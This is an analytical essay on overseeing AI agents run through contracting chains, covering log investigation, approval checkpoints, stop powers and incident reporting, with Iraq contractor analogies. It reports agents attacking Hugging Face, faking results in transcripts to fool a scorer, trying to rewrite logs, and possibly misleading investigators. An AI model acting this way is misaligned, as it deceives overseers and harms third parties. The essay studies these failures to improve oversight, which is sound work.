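The paper lists five parties who might be at fault for the wiped email setup, without choosing between them: the non-owner who asked, the agent, the owner who set no access controls, the makers of the agent software and the model's provider. Signed delegation would have resolved part of the question, because the non-owner had no grant and the agent's software could have checked for one and rejected the request. A court would still have to decide which of the others should have installed that check.

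### Identifying the agent that caused a failure

When several agents work together, an investigator can have a record of every command and still not know which agent caused a failure. Zhang and colleagues, in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), tested whether language models could work this out from the failure logs of 127 multi-agent systems. For each failure, people marked the responsible agent and the decisive error, the earliest step that, if corrected, would have made the task succeed. The best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%.

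Later in 2025, West and colleagues prompted a model to consider whether a different action would have changed the outcome. On the same data, it correctly identified the step that caused the failure in about 47% of cases from automatically generated systems and 29% of those from hand-built ones. Today's models are much stronger and probably score higher. But the question is still hypothetical, and the people who marked the logs had to discuss uncertain cases before they could agree. Courts ask a similar question in negligence cases when they consider whether the hospital would have avoided harm if a company had taken more care.

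### Reconstructing the Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, over which California has sued OpenAI, shows how hard it can be to trace agents' actions even without contractors. OpenAI had trained the models and was running the agents itself, so one company held most of the records. OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, work at its offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they could reconstruct.

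OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 took part in the attack. The investigators had a copy of the board and a set of transcripts that recorded each agent's reasoning and commands.

The investigators tested how complete the transcripts were by sampling messages from the board and looking in the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. OpenAI had picked the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. Using those, the investigators could find the author of only 3 of 15 sampled messages about the attack, and OpenAI's own larger check suggested that the set covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity. OpenAI then supplied about 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simpler and broader search. With these, the investigators found the exact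 action behind 93 of 100 sampled messages and identified a likely agent for six more. If they had stopped after their second visit, their account would have been detailed but based on a minority of the evidence. An investigator in the hospital example could run the same test by picking entries from the hospital's logs and looking for them in the operator's.

The records had other gaps. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock, and checked the method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Most transcripts were missing a little activity, partly because the agents' working environments had reset. Just before the main events, OpenAI erased an earlier message board when it replaced the board's software. After the incident, OpenAI cut off access to the model behind about 95% of the agents,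 so the investigators could not run it. Both steps may have been sensible for security, but a company should save a copy for investigators before it repairs a system or withdraws a model.

Agents had faked results in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to print "SPOOFTEST". The agents wanted to deceive an automatic scorer that they wrongly believed would read the transcripts. All the fakes that METR found were small, obvious tests, though it could not rule out subtler ones. Agents also tried to rewrite past log entries, but investigators used logs that the agents could not reach.

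Faked entries complicate the use of logs in court. Since December 2017, the Federal Rules of Evidence have let a qualified person certify in writing that a computer record is authentic, usually without calling a witness. A certificate could establish that a transcript came from OpenAI's system and that nobody had altered it since, but not that the command in it ever ran. A party that relies on an agent's log should therefore support it with records from the machine that the agent acted on. Hugging Face's staff, for example, reconstructed about 17,600 actions from their own logs.

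Finding out who had authorised the work was a separate problem. One agent, acting as a coordinator, sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, which often passed parts of the work on. METR sampled 30 agents and found that 9 had received work that started with the coordinator. OpenAI had given the coordinator no authority to direct an attack, but METR notes that the recipients may have taken its messages as instructions. Signed delegation would have exposed this lack of authority, because the coordinator could not have produced a grant for the work it assigned.

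The investigators could not read everything themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and one agent missed a large amount of data behind an early chart. The agents also ran on a model that had taken part in the incident, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled the investigators.

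### Privacy, trade secrets and cost

Full logs contain a lot of information about people who have done nothing wrong. Shapira and colleagues planted a fictional Social Security number and bank details in a mailbox, and the agent passed them to a stranger who asked for the whole email. A complete log of that exchange would have stored the same details again. But an investigator can establish who authorised what without all of this information. A grant can identify the shift manager by staff number, while the operator keeps the name. The operator can also encrypt the contents of messages and delete them sooner, while keeping a digital fingerprint of each message. The fingerprint proves that a surviving copy is genuine, but it is no help if no copy survives.

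The EU's AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. A victim may discover an intrusion more than six months after it happens. Grants contain so little personal information that companies could reasonably keep them for years.

Trade secrecy is harder to accommodate because transcripts that explain an accident may also reveal how a developer trains its models. OpenAI gave the investigators unredacted transcripts but controlled what they could publish. It allowed thirty direct excerpts of the agents' reasoning, required the rest to be paraphrased, and removed some figures and methods. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to its conclusions, except where its report noted otherwise. So a company can show investigators its secrets without making them public. But OpenAI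 also set the dates in scope, and the agreed questions excluded its safeguards and how the behaviour arose in training. A reader of the version posted on the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, called these terms extremely restrictive and wanted the kind of access that US air accident investigators have.

In the hospital example, an investigator would have to negotiate such terms with several companies, any of which might refuse. The agency should settle the terms beforehand, in a clause that every company passes down to its subcontractors. The clause could give a named investigator access to the full records after an accident and let the companies object only to publication.

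Investigations can be expensive. METR's team used roughly $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free, to answer narrow questions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months. Most of the expense comes from reading the records of a very large incident. One agent's night of patching would produce far less to read, and the grants are short text files. Still, a small operator may struggle to store complete transcripts securely. The agency could store them instead, which would also keep the operator and the agent from accessing them.

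The contracts could also include a presumption that if a company cannot produce its grant, it approved whatever the next company did. In the example with the missing record, the prime contractor would then have to disprove the operator's account, which would give it a reason to keep the record. The presumption should be rebuttable, because otherwise a careful company that lost its records in a disk failure could be held responsible for an order it never gave.

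## Supervising an agent that another company runs

Grants and logs help an investigator after an accident. Preventing an accident or cutting it short requires somebody who watches the agent while it works and has the power to intervene. In the hospital example, the federal agency is two contracts away from the technician on the night shift. The US government was often also two contracts away from its guards, and it never had enough of the named officials it relied on to check contractors' work.

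### The official who checks the work

A contracting officer signs a federal contract and is normally the only person who can change it. That officer may manage dozens of contracts from an office in another country, so he or she appoints a contracting officer's representative, ideally someone who works near the contractor and understands the job. The representative inspects the work, reports on it and often reviews the invoices.

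If the work is poor, the government can reject it, pay less for it or make the contractor redo it. The contracting officer can also order work to stop. Under the Defense Department's standard clause for contractors who accompany the forces abroad, the officer can make a company replace, at its own expense, anyone who endangers the mission or breaks the contract's rules. The representative cannot stop work or have anyone replaced, and has to call the officer.

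The delay from that call matters little when the problem is a badly run dining hall, but an agent can do a lot of damage before the representative makes it. The officer's orders also go to the prime contractor, not the operator. Removal is less effective too, because a replacement agent may have the same flaw, so a removal order should name the agent's version and cover every copy. Withholding a month's fee would hurt the operator, but the fee is probably tiny compared with the hospital's $10 million loss.

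### Too few people to check

In 2007 the Secretary of the Army asked an independent commission, chaired by the former defense official Jacques Gansler, what had gone wrong with the Army's contracting in war zones. The commission found that the Army had cut its contracting staff from about 10,000 in 1990 to about 5,500 by 1996 and kept it there, while annual contract actions rose from 52,900 in 1992 to 398,700 in 2006 (Commission on Army Acquisition and Program Management in Expeditionary Operations, *Urgent Reform Required*, 2007). The annual number of actions per employee therefore rose from fewer than ten to more than seventy.

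Only 38% of the Army's contracting staff in the war zone were certified for their jobs. The commission called the training of contracting officer's representatives "an ad hoc after-thought at best". Sometimes only the contractor knew whether it had done the work, and the commission heard that checking work after a contract was signed had become a "pick-up game".

The commission also linked poor training to fraud. Of 96 Army personnel under investigation, 78 were not trained contracting officers, and the Army accounted for 77 of 78 open cases even though the Air Force supplied about 70% of the contracting staff. However, 57 of the 96 were comptrollers, technical advisers and others who were not contracting staff, which weakens this comparison. The staffing figures are harder to dismiss, and more than 100 witnesses were unusually unanimous about the problems.

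Other inquiries found much the same. The Army's investigation of Abu Ghraib concluded in 2004 that nobody was credibly overseeing the interrogation contract there. In January 2010, the Special Inspector General for Iraq Reconstruction reported that the State Department had long relied on a single representative in Iraq to oversee a police-training contract that had cost about $2.5 billion. Government Executive's *Panel finds contracting blunders hinder wartime operations* (2009) reports that the Commission on Wartime Contracting counted more than 240,000 contractor employees in Iraq and Afghanistan and found most representatives undertrained and overworked. The commission's final report, two years later, still called the contracting workforces at both departments inadequate, according to Federal News Network's *Waste, fraud in Iraq put all eyes on DoD contracting*.

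### Officials in the convoys

The Gansler Commission left private security contracts to a separate State Department review, which began after Blackwater guards killed civilians at Nisour Square in September 2007. In early October, before the review was complete, Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice ordered the department's own security agents to ride with Blackwater's convoys. She also had cameras installed in the vehicles and told the department to record radio traffic and keep the vehicles' tracking data. In December the State and Defense Departments agreed on common rules for guards and on coordinating their movements.

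Until then, the department had mostly monitored the result it cared about, the safety of the officials Blackwater protected. None of them had been killed, as the company's defenders often pointed out, but that record didn't show how the guards treated other drivers. The cameras and the accompanying agents let the department see those encounters for itself. An agency that judges its patching agent by the number of flaws fixed would likewise not see how the agent's work affected the hospital.

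The limited evidence available suggests that the changes helped. The Government Accountability Office concluded in July 2008 that oversight and coordination had improved, but that both departments had more to do to sustain the improvement. Violence across Iraq was also falling sharply in 2008, so fewer shootings by guards would not prove that the cameras had worked. The most direct measure also required a lot of staff, since every convoy needed an official in it.

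Cameras carry over to software fairly easily, as logs that the operator cannot edit. Nobody can ride along with an agent, because it works too fast. The nearest equivalent is the checkpoint that tests each command against the grants and sends the few that need human review to a person.

### What to approve, sample or block

An agent should get approval before taking any action that is hard to undo or could harm people outside the contract. Most of what a patching agent does meets neither condition. In the hospital example, the agency might have divided the work like this:

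| What the agent wants to do | Check | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Read the software version on a listed server | Random sample the next day | Prime contractor |
| Install a routine patch on a listed server | Approval of one list for the whole night | Prime contractor |
| Restart a server that the public uses | Approval each time | Agency's duty officer |
| Create an account or widen its own access | Approval each time, in office hours only | Agency's named official |
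| Connect to a system that is not on the list | Software blocks it and pauses the agent | Operator's technician investigates |

Adding more actions to the approval rows soon defeats the purpose of requiring approval. If thirty copies of the agent each ask ten questions a night, and a careful answer takes two minutes, the answers take ten hours, so a technician with an eight-hour shift will start approving without reading.

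Sampling has the opposite weakness. Suppose the agent runs 5,000 commands in a night, five of them touch the hospital's server, and a reviewer reads 50 commands chosen at random. The sample has about a 5% chance of including any of the five. To raise that to 95%, the reviewer would have to read around 2,250 commands. Random samples are good at revealing a common fault, such as careless testing after patches, but they usually miss a rare and serious one, so the last row of the table relies on a fixed rule that covers every command.

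The person supervising the agent should not be paid per patch. The operator's technician will see an alarm first, but the agency's representative should check the technician's work against the agency's own server records. Otherwise, the agency will know only what the contractor tells it. A second AI system can read every command and flag unusual ones. It should preferably run on a different developer's model, because two copies of the same model may miss the same things.

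### When an agency has nobody to review

This supervision requires staff that some agencies no longer have. At a conference in October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because the department lacked the people and the contract support. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that Rojas wanted agents to do the work and then report back.

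Rojas proposed giving agents "minimal privileges, minimal role", and letting them run without a person only where the agency had analysed its networks, walled off the sensitive parts and had a good way of managing risk. Software would monitor the networks and tools continuously. In the hospital example, minimal privileges for the integrator's account would have helped more than a tired reviewer. But continuous monitoring only produces alarms that someone still has to answer, and an agency that has cut both its staff and its contract support may have nobody to do that either.

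Officials at the same event described other approaches. Ajay Phogat, of Customs and Border Protection, still wanted people in the loop. The National Nuclear Security Administration permits only specific models and monitors them continuously, so that it knows what to expect of them. The National Institutes of Health is building a system for deploying AI tools with the institute's policies already attached. The Library of Congress has a separate operations role to support staff who build AI tools, and it gets more proposals for experiments than it can support. The State Department teaches new foreign service officers which tools they may use and how. These are officials' descriptions of their own plans, and Will gives no figures on how well any of them catches mistakes. The Library's practice may be the easiest to copy because it limits experiments to the number its staff can support, the reverse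 of what the Army did in the 1990s.

### Who can stop the agent at night?

There are several ways to stop an agent, and they have different effects. The operator can halt the program, the owner of a system can cancel the agent's account there, the hosting company can switch off the server, and a developer that hosts the model can refuse further requests. If the agency cancelled every account on its own servers, its systems would be safe, but the agent would still have access to the hospital's systems. If the developer cut off the model, any script the agent had already started could keep running.

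The operator is best placed to intervene first. Its staff should be on duty while the agent runs, and they know whether a strange command is part of the job. They can also let the agent finish installing a patch before stopping it, if stopping midway would leave a server broken. But the operator earns money while the agent runs and may owe a penalty for unfinished work, so it has reasons to delay stopping the agent. The contract should excuse the operator from penalties for any stop it makes in good faith.

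If the client has the power to order a stop, the decision rests with the body that answers to the public and has less reason to protect the contractor's schedule. But the client may mistake a normal operation for an attack, and it needs a duty officer who knows which command or telephone number to use. In the hospital example, the register had no telephone number for the night shift, so the agency could not have used its right to order a stop until morning.

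The developer may be the only company that can see the same failure across two hundred customers, but it is also the furthest from the work and cannot easily tell an authorised test from an intrusion. If it has to intervene, it can often cut off a single access key instead of stopping every customer's agent. For a patching contract, it would be sensible for the operator to act first, then the agency, with the developer free to act if an agent is attacking outsiders and neither of the others answers.

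Ten minutes is a reasonable deadline for a person, but an agent running one command a second can run 600 in that time. The first stop therefore has to be automatic. Someone other than the technician whose shift is falling behind should then decide whether to restart the agent.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A military client may not want its developer to have any such power, even as a last resort. The Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The designation barred contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor, so in effect it ordered the company's removal further down the contracting chain too.

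The department feared that a supplier with strong views could interfere with a war. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote in March 2026 that Anthropic might try to disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. By his account, Anthropic's leaders also said at a meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits, a condition no commander could accept. An Anthropic executive added to the distrust by asking another contractor about Claude's use in an operation.

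Anthropic answered that once it delivered a model to the department's systems, it could not "access, alter, or shut down" the model or see what users typed. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) accepted this as undisputed. An update required a whole new model, which the department and its cloud providers tested before use. The limits on surveillance and weapons existed only in the contract. After Anthropic submitted this evidence, the government stopped relying on the risk of a mid-operation shutdown and argued instead that the company might poison a future version.

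On August 27 Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising it, denied it a fair process and misused the statute, which concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system. She noted that Michael had emailed Anthropic the day after the designation to say the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The department could still buy from someone else.

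The department had made a parallel designation under a 2018 law, and only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, could review that designation. On September 25 the court upheld it by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its use. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. He added that the dispute over the operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform. The majority also held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

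A developer influences a model mainly by training it before delivery, and will train the next version too, so the majority's case did not depend on a remote switch. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that Katsas said at the May hearing that AI would be "totally different" three months later. Such changes are a problem for any client. Testing each version reduces the problem, but no test covers everything a general-purpose model might refuse to do in a war.

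Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had aimed the law at deceptive and subversive acts. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, quotes her warning that on the majority's reading a contractor becomes a risk simply by being willing and able to enforce its contract. The majority answered that the law depends on what Anthropic does, not why. Under its reading, the department must also find that exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure is reasonably available, so not every restriction is grounds for exclusion. Still, Henderson's reading fits the facts better. Anthropic had stated its limits openly, and one of the refusals the government cited involved a health agency using the ordinary commercial version, a problem Anthropic then worked to fix.

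The two rulings are partly compatible because the statutes are worded differently, but they conflict on whether the government was retaliating. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that the company argued the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would agree to rehear the case. The exclusion under the 2018 law stands until the court acts.

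A developer needs control over its model to answer for it, but a client may refuse to let the developer keep that control. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon is meant to let OpenAI keep some of it. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) reports that OpenAI runs the model only in the cloud, controls access and monitoring, and has its own security-cleared staff involved. Tillipman asks which term would prevail if those controls blocked a use that the contract allowed, and the published parts of the agreement do not settle this.

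A client can reasonably insist on running a fixed copy that nobody outside can stop, but it should then supervise that copy itself and name the official who will do so. The developer would still answer for how it trained and tested the model, but it could hardly answer for work it could not see or stop. An agency that is only buying patches would probably do better to let the developer keep a narrow power to stop the agent.

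### Signs that supervision exists only on paper

An auditor could look for these signs in a few days, mostly without any technical knowledge.

- The contract names a supervisor who has changed jobs, or whose other duties fill the week.
- The reviewer has approved everything. Three hundred approvals in an hour means twelve seconds each.
- All the supervisor's information comes from the contractor, or from the agent's own summaries.
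- Warnings have no consequences. From 2007 the State Department repeatedly warned the company guarding its embassy in Kabul about failings that included too few guards, and extended the contract anyway. In 2009 photographs of the guards' drunken parties reached the press.
- A rule exists but nobody checks that people follow it, as when Fluor failed to escort a worker at Bagram air base who turned out to be a suicide bomber.
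- The agent has gained new tools since the client last decided which actions need approval.
- Nobody has ever tried to stop the agent at 3 a.m. The agency can find out by telephoning the operator on an ordinary night, asking for a stop and timing it.
- Reviewers miss planted errors. The agency can slip a few harmless forbidden commands into the logs and count how many come back marked.

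## Reporting incidents up the chain

A test call at 3 a.m. checks whether the client can reach the operator, but the client also needs the operator to call when something goes wrong, and the operator often has reasons not to. Security contractors in Iraq filed hundreds of reports about shootings and crashes, but some were false, others never reached the right office, and officials did little about many of the reports they received.

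### What Blackwater reported

Two weeks after the Nisour Square killings, the House Oversight Committee's majority staff published *Additional Information about Blackwater USA* (2007), a memorandum based mainly on 437 of Blackwater's own incident reports. The staff counted 195 incidents between January 2005 and September 12, 2007 in which the company's guards fired their weapons in Iraq, about 1.4 a week. The guards fired first in 163 of them, or 84%, although the contract allowed only defensive force. Up to April 2007, Blackwater had 168 shooting incidents, compared with 102 for DynCorp and 36 for Triple Canopy, the other two companies that protected American diplomats. But Triple Canopy's guards fired first in 83% of their incidents, almost the same share as Blackwater's 85%.

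The rules allowed guards to fire first to prevent "imminent and grave danger", and a car that kept coming towards a convoy might have carried a bomb. The reports seldom showed whether a shooting was within the rules, because the guards usually fired from a moving vehicle and drove on without checking whether they had hit anyone. The 16 Iraqi casualties in the reports are therefore a minimum.

Some reports were missing or wrong. In June 2005, Blackwater guards in Al-Hillah killed a father of six who, according to his brothers, was standing at the side of the street. A State Department email said that the guards failed to report the shooting and covered it up. That November, a Blackwater convoy hit 18 vehicles on one round trip to the Oil Ministry, and the company itself called the team's written statements "at best, dishonest reporting". Two team members lost their jobs.

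Learning of an incident promptly did not guarantee a serious response. On Christmas Eve 2006, a drunk Blackwater contractor shot and killed a guard for Iraq's vice president. The State Department knew at once, and less than 36 hours later the contractor flew out of the country with the department's authorization. The embassy's second-in-command suggested paying the guard's family $250,000. The department's security service objected that such a sum might tempt Iraqis to get themselves killed. The department and Blackwater settled on $15,000, compared with the $5,000 the department had asked for in the case of the man in Al-Hillah.

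The committee's staff found no sign in the documents that the department had tried to restrain Blackwater or had questioned how often its guards fired first. The department may have taken steps that were not recorded there. Still, its deputy secretary had just told the Senate that managers reviewed every shooting, and the documents did not support that claim.

Blackwater's heaviest punishment was dismissal. It had dismissed 122 people under its State Department contract, including 28 over weapons incidents, six for lying or failing to report an incident, and four for embarrassing the company publicly, including by talking to the media without permission. The numbers are small, but a guard could reasonably have concluded that talking to outsiders was about as risky as failing to report an incident.

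### The 2009 audit

After Nisour Square, the military set up two new offices in Iraq. The Contractor Operations Cells collected incident reports, and the Armed Contractor Oversight Division had to make sure that someone tracked and investigated each one. A security company working for the Defense Department had to alert the cells immediately and send a first report within four hours. The company then had to do its own investigation and send a final report within 96 hours. The embassy's security office kept its own list, defined serious incidents more narrowly, and wanted to hear from its contractors within an hour.

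The Special Inspector General for Iraq Reconstruction (SIGIR) tested this system by comparing the offices' databases with one another and with companies' records. SIGIR's *Opportunities To Improve Processes for Reporting, Investigating, and Remediating Serious Incidents* (2009) found that the cells had recorded 784 serious incidents in about a year, roughly one for every 117 missions. But one company said it had reported 55 incidents, while the cells had records of 49. Another company had to report to both the cells and the embassy, and the records disagreed on 5 of its 13 incidents.

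More incidents were lost at the next step, where the oversight division tracked 264 (43%) of the 618 incidents the cells recorded between May 2008 and February 2009. It chose these without written criteria. SIGIR also identified 47 incidents that appeared to require a formal Army investigation because they involved death, serious injury or more than $10,000 of damage. The division's database included 21 of the 47, and listed a formal Army investigation for two and no further action for seven. An official said the division did not demand investigations of harm caused by the enemy, which may account for part of the gap.

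Officials at four organisations, including the oversight division, told SIGIR that they had no visibility of security companies working as subcontractors. SIGIR also cites an audit of companies guarding American aid projects. One company had ten serious incidents in seven months, but the organisation that hired it had records of only four, the cells five, the oversight division four and the embassy three. Some companies did not understand the rules, and three had been sending their reports to an Army logistics centre by mistake.

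SIGIR's *Investigation and Remediation Records Concerning Incidents of Weapons Discharges* (2009), which followed in July, covered only incidents in which the Defense Department's contractors fired a weapon. The oversight division had tracked 104 of the 109 incidents, a far better result, but had no documents to verify what anyone had done about 56 of them. None of the 109 injured an Iraqi civilian. This is a striking change from the Blackwater figures, but the incidents involved different companies in a calmer country, and the count includes only shootings that companies reported.

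For another audit that July, field commanders told SIGIR (2009) that the new procedures for coordinating contractors with combat operations were generally effective. But Human Rights First's *State of Affairs Three Years After Nisoor Square* still pointed to serious deficiencies in how agencies reported and investigated incidents. Both judgements can be true, because a commander can know where a convoy is without learning what its guards did on the way.

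### Rules for armed contractors

Congress had ordered permanent rules in 2008. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Private Security Contractors (PSCs) Operating in Contingency Operations, Humanitarian or Peace Operations* (2011), better known as 32 CFR part 159, lists six kinds of incident that require a report:

- a guard fires a weapon;
- a guard is killed or injured on duty;
- a guard comes under attack;
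- a guard's conduct kills or injures someone else;
- a guard's or company's conduct destroys property;
- a guard uses a non-lethal device, such as a dazzling laser, against a perceived threat in an incident that could significantly affect American objectives.

The regulation covers Defense Department contractors and subcontractors at any tier, but it sets no deadline for reporting incidents. Regional commanders write the detailed procedures, which specify who receives the reports, and must also provide for an independent review of each incident. The rules for defense contractors do not apply to contracts supporting intelligence activities.

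The matching contract clause, *Defense Contractors Performing Private Security Functions Outside the United States* (2023), requires each contractor to ensure that its guards follow those procedures. The contractor must also give investigators relevant information and access to employees, but keeps its legal privileges. If it fails to comply, the government can have guards replaced at the contractor's expense, cut award fees and record the failure for future contracting officers to see. A contractor must still report incidents even if another company broke the clause or an agency neglected its oversight.

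A guard company has to report a shooting whether or not it thinks the shooting was justified. If companies could decide which shootings to report, they would often decide in their own favour. The rules for AI mostly let the company decide which incidents to report.

### What the AI rules require

Four rules now cover, or soon will cover, incidents involving AI systems.

| Rule | Who must report | To whom | Deadline | Start |
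|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developer | State authorities | 72 hours | January 1, 2027 |
| Article 73 of the EU's AI Act | Provider of a high-risk system | National market surveillance authority | Usually 15 days, 10 after a death, 2 for the gravest disruptions | December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 |
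| GSA's AI clause | Prime contractor | Contracting officer | 72 hours for a material violation of the clause | October 19, 2026 |

California's law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so it covers only the few companies that train the largest models. New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Operators that run agents and integrators that rent models have not trained a model themselves, so neither law requires them to report anything to the state or to the developer. This weakens the developer's own duty to report, which begins only when the developer learns of an incident, because the companies most likely to see one don't have to tell the developer.

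The laws also set a high threshold for reportable incidents. California's "critical safety incidents" include a loss of control over a model that injures or kills someone, and harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. They also include some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control. New York's definition, as amended in 2026, is broadly similar. An incident that cost a hospital $10 million but hurt nobody would probably not qualify, even if the developer had observed it directly.

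European law spreads the duty more widely, to companies that only use an agent. A deployer that identifies a serious incident with a high-risk system must immediately inform the provider and the authorities. Serious incidents include serious harm to health, property or the environment. But these duties start only when the postponed high-risk rules do, and those rules would probably not cover a patching agent. Under a separate duty, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must already report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

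GSA's clause comes closest to the hospital example because it applies to federal contracts. PubKGroup (2026) listed a 72-hour incident notification among the requirements of the June draft. In the final version, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the prime contractor has 72 hours to notify the contracting officer of a material violation of the clause. The contractor must therefore decide that a material violation occurred before it has to report anything. The clause mainly protects government data, so damage to a hospital's server might not be a violation. A subcontractor that receives the clause would presumably have to give similar notice, but the wording of the subcontract may determine whether that notice goes to the prime contractor or to the agency.

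None of the four rules clearly requires anyone to report the hospital's accident. Other laws might, for example if the agent had exposed patients' records. An agency that wants to hear about such accidents has to require reports in its contract.

### Nine days or four hours

Suppose the contract gives each company 72 hours after learning of an incident to tell the next one. The agent disables the booking server, and the operator's technician notices at once. The operator takes it for a software fault and reports it to the integrator. The integrator examines the agent and tells the prime contractor, which tells the agency. If each company uses its full 72 hours, the agency learns of the incident nine days after it happened, without any company breaking the contract.

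| Arrangement | Latest time the agency hears | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 72 hours each for operator, integrator and prime contractor | 2 a.m. on Wednesday of the following week | 9 days |
| 72 hours each, but the operator reports straight to the prime contractor | 2 a.m. on Sunday | 6 days |
| One 72-hour clock from when the first company knows | 2 a.m. on Thursday | 3 days |
| Operator reports directly to the agency within four hours | 6 a.m. on Monday | 4 hours |

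Each additional company in the reporting route can add up to three days. If the hosting company had noticed the incident first and told the operator, the agency could have waited twelve days. European privacy law similarly sets separate deadlines for each step. A processor must tell the controller about a data breach "without undue delay", and the controller then has 72 hours from becoming aware of it to tell the regulator.

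A single reporting deadline for the whole chain keeps the delay the same however long the chain is. Article 73 of the EU AI Act partly does this, since its 15 days can run from when the deployer becomes aware of the incident, even if the provider hears later. But a prime contractor could then miss the deadline before it had heard of the incident. That risk would give it good reason to demand quicker reports from its subcontractors, which is what the agency wants, but it should be able to recover any penalty from the company that caused the delay.

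Direct reporting is faster and prevents a company in the middle from softening the message. It has worked in other contracts. In Iraq, security companies sent their reports straight to the military's operations cells. The Defense Department's standard clause on cyber incidents requires subcontractors to report directly to the department within 72 hours and to give the company above them the report's reference number.

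Prime contractors can fairly object that a technician may misread an alarm, and that the agency may order a stop that costs them money before they have had a chance to check the facts. Splitting the report in two would help. The first part, due within hours, would state only what happened, when, on which machines and whether the agent was still running. The explanation could follow in a few days, after the companies had compared their logs. The operator should send the first part to the agency and the prime contractor at the same time through a single address, because companies in SIGIR's audit that had to report to two offices sometimes told only one of them.

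Every arrangement in the table depends on somebody noticing the incident. If the operator's alarms covered only the agency's servers, the hospital's receptionists would be the first to know, and none of the reporting clocks would start until one of the companies heard from them. The contract should also define when a company has learned of an incident. An alarm on a technician's screen is a clear starting point, unlike a manager's conclusion that an incident has occurred, which the manager can delay.

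### Why companies stay silent

An operator that reports an accident risks losing its contract, and if it doesn't report, the client may never find out. The prime contractor faces the same risk when it reports to the agency. Comparing suppliers by incident counts makes this worse. Aegis, a British company, had the most recorded incidents in SIGIR's 2009 audit, 224 of 784, but an earlier SIGIR review had found that Aegis was complying with the requirement to report. A client that preferred companies with fewer recorded incidents might have hired one that was worse at reporting.

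Fear of lawsuits also discourages reporting. The hospital's lawyers could use a frank account of what went wrong, so the operator's own lawyers may advise saying as little as possible until they know who will sue. Individuals have similar fears about prosecution, and official pressure on them to talk can make prosecution harder. The State Department compelled the Nisour Square guards to give statements, which later damaged the case against them.

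Secrecy can hinder reporting throughout the chain. A developer may not want customers to know about a weakness that attackers could use, and an integrator may have signed a confidentiality agreement that forbids describing the model's behaviour. On classified work, a company may not know whom it is allowed to tell. Confidentiality clauses should therefore exempt incident reports to the client and investigators.

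The client may also want an incident kept quiet. After the Christmas Eve shooting, a State Department security official wrote that the department wanted to help Blackwater resolve the matter "so we can continue with our protective mission". Similarly, an agency that depends on its patching agent may not want to learn that the agent broke into a hospital, especially if the agency would then have to tell the hospital.

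### Making reports more likely

People who report incidents need protection from retaliation by their employers. Federal law forbids contractors and subcontractors from punishing an employee for telling the officials responsible for a contract about a substantial danger to public health or safety, or a violation of law related to the contract. This may give the operator's night technician some protection. California's SB 53 also protects AI workers, but mainly frontier developers' own employees who work on serious safety risks, so a subcontractor's technician would have to rely on other laws.

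Companies may need some protection too. Pilots in the United States who report an inadvertent mistake to NASA's confidential system within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, though this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. An agency could similarly promise not to hold a prompt, honest report of a near miss against a contractor. If the agent had harmed someone, a prompt report might reduce the contract penalty, but the hospital should keep its right to sue and to obtain the original logs.

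Penalties for silence are necessary, but they are hard to set high enough. Suppose reporting an accident would certainly cost the operator a $2 million contract, while staying silent carries a 10% chance of being discovered and losing the contract anyway. The penalty for silence would have to exceed $18 million before reporting became cheaper, and a small operator could not pay that. If the chance of discovery rose to 50%, a penalty just above $2 million would be enough. Real companies do not calculate so neatly, but the example suggests that an agency should spend more effort on discovering incidents than on raising fines.

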